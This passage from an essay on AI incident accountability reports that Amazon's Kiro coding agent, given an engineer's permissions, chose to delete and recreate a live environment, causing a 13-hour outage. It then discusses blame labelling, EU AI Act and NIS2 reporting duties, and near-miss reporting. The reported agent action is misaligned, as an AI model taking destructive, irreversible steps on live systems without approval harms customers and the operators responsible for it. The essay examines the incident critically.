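Amazon had already faced a similar argument over an AWS disruption in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a February 2026 *Financial Times* report based on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Kiro reportedly had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and nobody else had to approve the change.

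Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking AWS spending, in one region. Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting. Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

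The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was disputing which part of the business the outage had affected.

Amazon's argument about permissions is correct but incomplete. An engineer with the same access could have deleted the same environment, but investigators should also apply the substitution test to the agent by asking whether a competent engineer given that task would have chosen to delete a live system. If hardly any would, the agent's choice contributed to the outage even though the permissions made it possible. Amazon doesn't discuss what Kiro chose or why in its reply. The record of Kiro's actions, the engineer's instructions and any authorisation request would help to settle the question, but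 none of them is public.

### How companies label these failures

Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses Amazon of protecting its AI's reputation to the detriment of its engineers. Quinn, who consults on AWS costs and often satirizes the company, can't recall AWS publicly demanding that the newspaper correct its coverage of a routine outage.

Amazon used the label before Kiro existed, however. Axios' *Amazon blames human error for Tuesday's massive AWS outage* (2017) covers a failure in which an employee mistyped a command and took too many servers offline. Amazon has also been much more open than it was in these disputes. According to heise online's *AWS Outage*, it published a comprehensive analysis within days of a large outage in October 2025. That outage affected many more people than Kiro's did, which may partly explain the difference.

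Amazon was the developer, the deploying organisation and the operator's employer in both disputes. It makes no difference to a shopper who lost an order whether Amazon's engineer, its AI tool or its approval process failed, because Amazon is responsible for all three. The choice between "user error" and "AI error" matters more to the engineers, whose conduct is in question, and to businesses deciding whether to buy Kiro. Amazon has a commercial reason to prefer "user error", but these are weaker examples of a moral crumple zone than Tempe because Amazon named no individual and there is no public sign that it punished anyone.

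A company's fix is often better evidence of what caused a failure than the cause it names. AWS's guidance warns against identifying human error without doing anything to prevent it, and after the Kiro disruption the company began requiring a second reviewer for everyone. If one user's mistake had been the whole explanation, retraining that user would have been enough, so AWS acted as though its approval system had been too weak.

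### Duties to report serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets out the deadlines, which run from when the provider learns of the incident.

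| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious breach affecting people across several EU countries | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

A provider can send an incomplete report first. It must tell the authority before altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. The deploying organisation must tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deploying organisation takes over the provider's duties.

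The draft excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users" from reporting. Yet one of its examples of a reportable incident is a physician who makes a wrong diagnosis after an AI misreads a scan, so following bad AI advice should normally count as an incident the AI indirectly caused. A provider could still classify such a case as user error and not report it, and the authority might never know to investigate. The Commission should narrow the exclusion.

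The European Commission originally expected these rules to apply from August 2026. In practice, the reporting duty should now start at the same time as the postponed duties for high-risk systems, in December 2027 at the earliest. None of these duties would cover the lockout draft.

The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, already applies to sectors such as energy, transport and water. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month after that. The duty covers incidents that have caused, or could cause, severe disruption to a service. It applies whether a person or an AI made the mistake, so a company can't avoid reporting by changing which one it blames. To avoid duplication, the Commission's draft limits Article 73 reports in these sectors to breaches of fundamental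 rights.

American workplace rules also apply regardless of who wrote a procedure. If the worker in the lockout factory loses the arm or is admitted to hospital for treatment, the employer must tell OSHA within 24 hours. The employer generally has to report a death within eight hours.

### What near-miss reporting needs

Most near misses fall outside these duties, so organisations depend on staff to report them voluntarily. People will do so only if a report can't easily be used against them. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. It removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system works partly because NASA has no power to punish pilots.

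Reporting also has to be quick. A supervisor with forty documents to clear will not complete a five-page form. A button on the review screen could save the request, the AI's output and the model version, so the supervisor only has to add one sentence about what was wrong.

Staff need to know what to report. A workable rule for a factory is "any AI output that could have hurt someone if we had followed it", which leaves out spelling mistakes. Managers should tell the person who reported a problem what they changed, since people stop reporting if nothing seems to happen. They should not reward a department for having few reports, because the easiest way to have few is to leave problems unreported.

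Near misses with AI are worth sharing outside the organisation because thousands of customers may use the same model. Public databases are little help because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, they usually lack the logs needed to find a cause. When a technician sends back a draft because it omits the trapped air, the factory should report the omission to the developer and include the request and the model version, since another factory may already have approved a procedure with the same gap.
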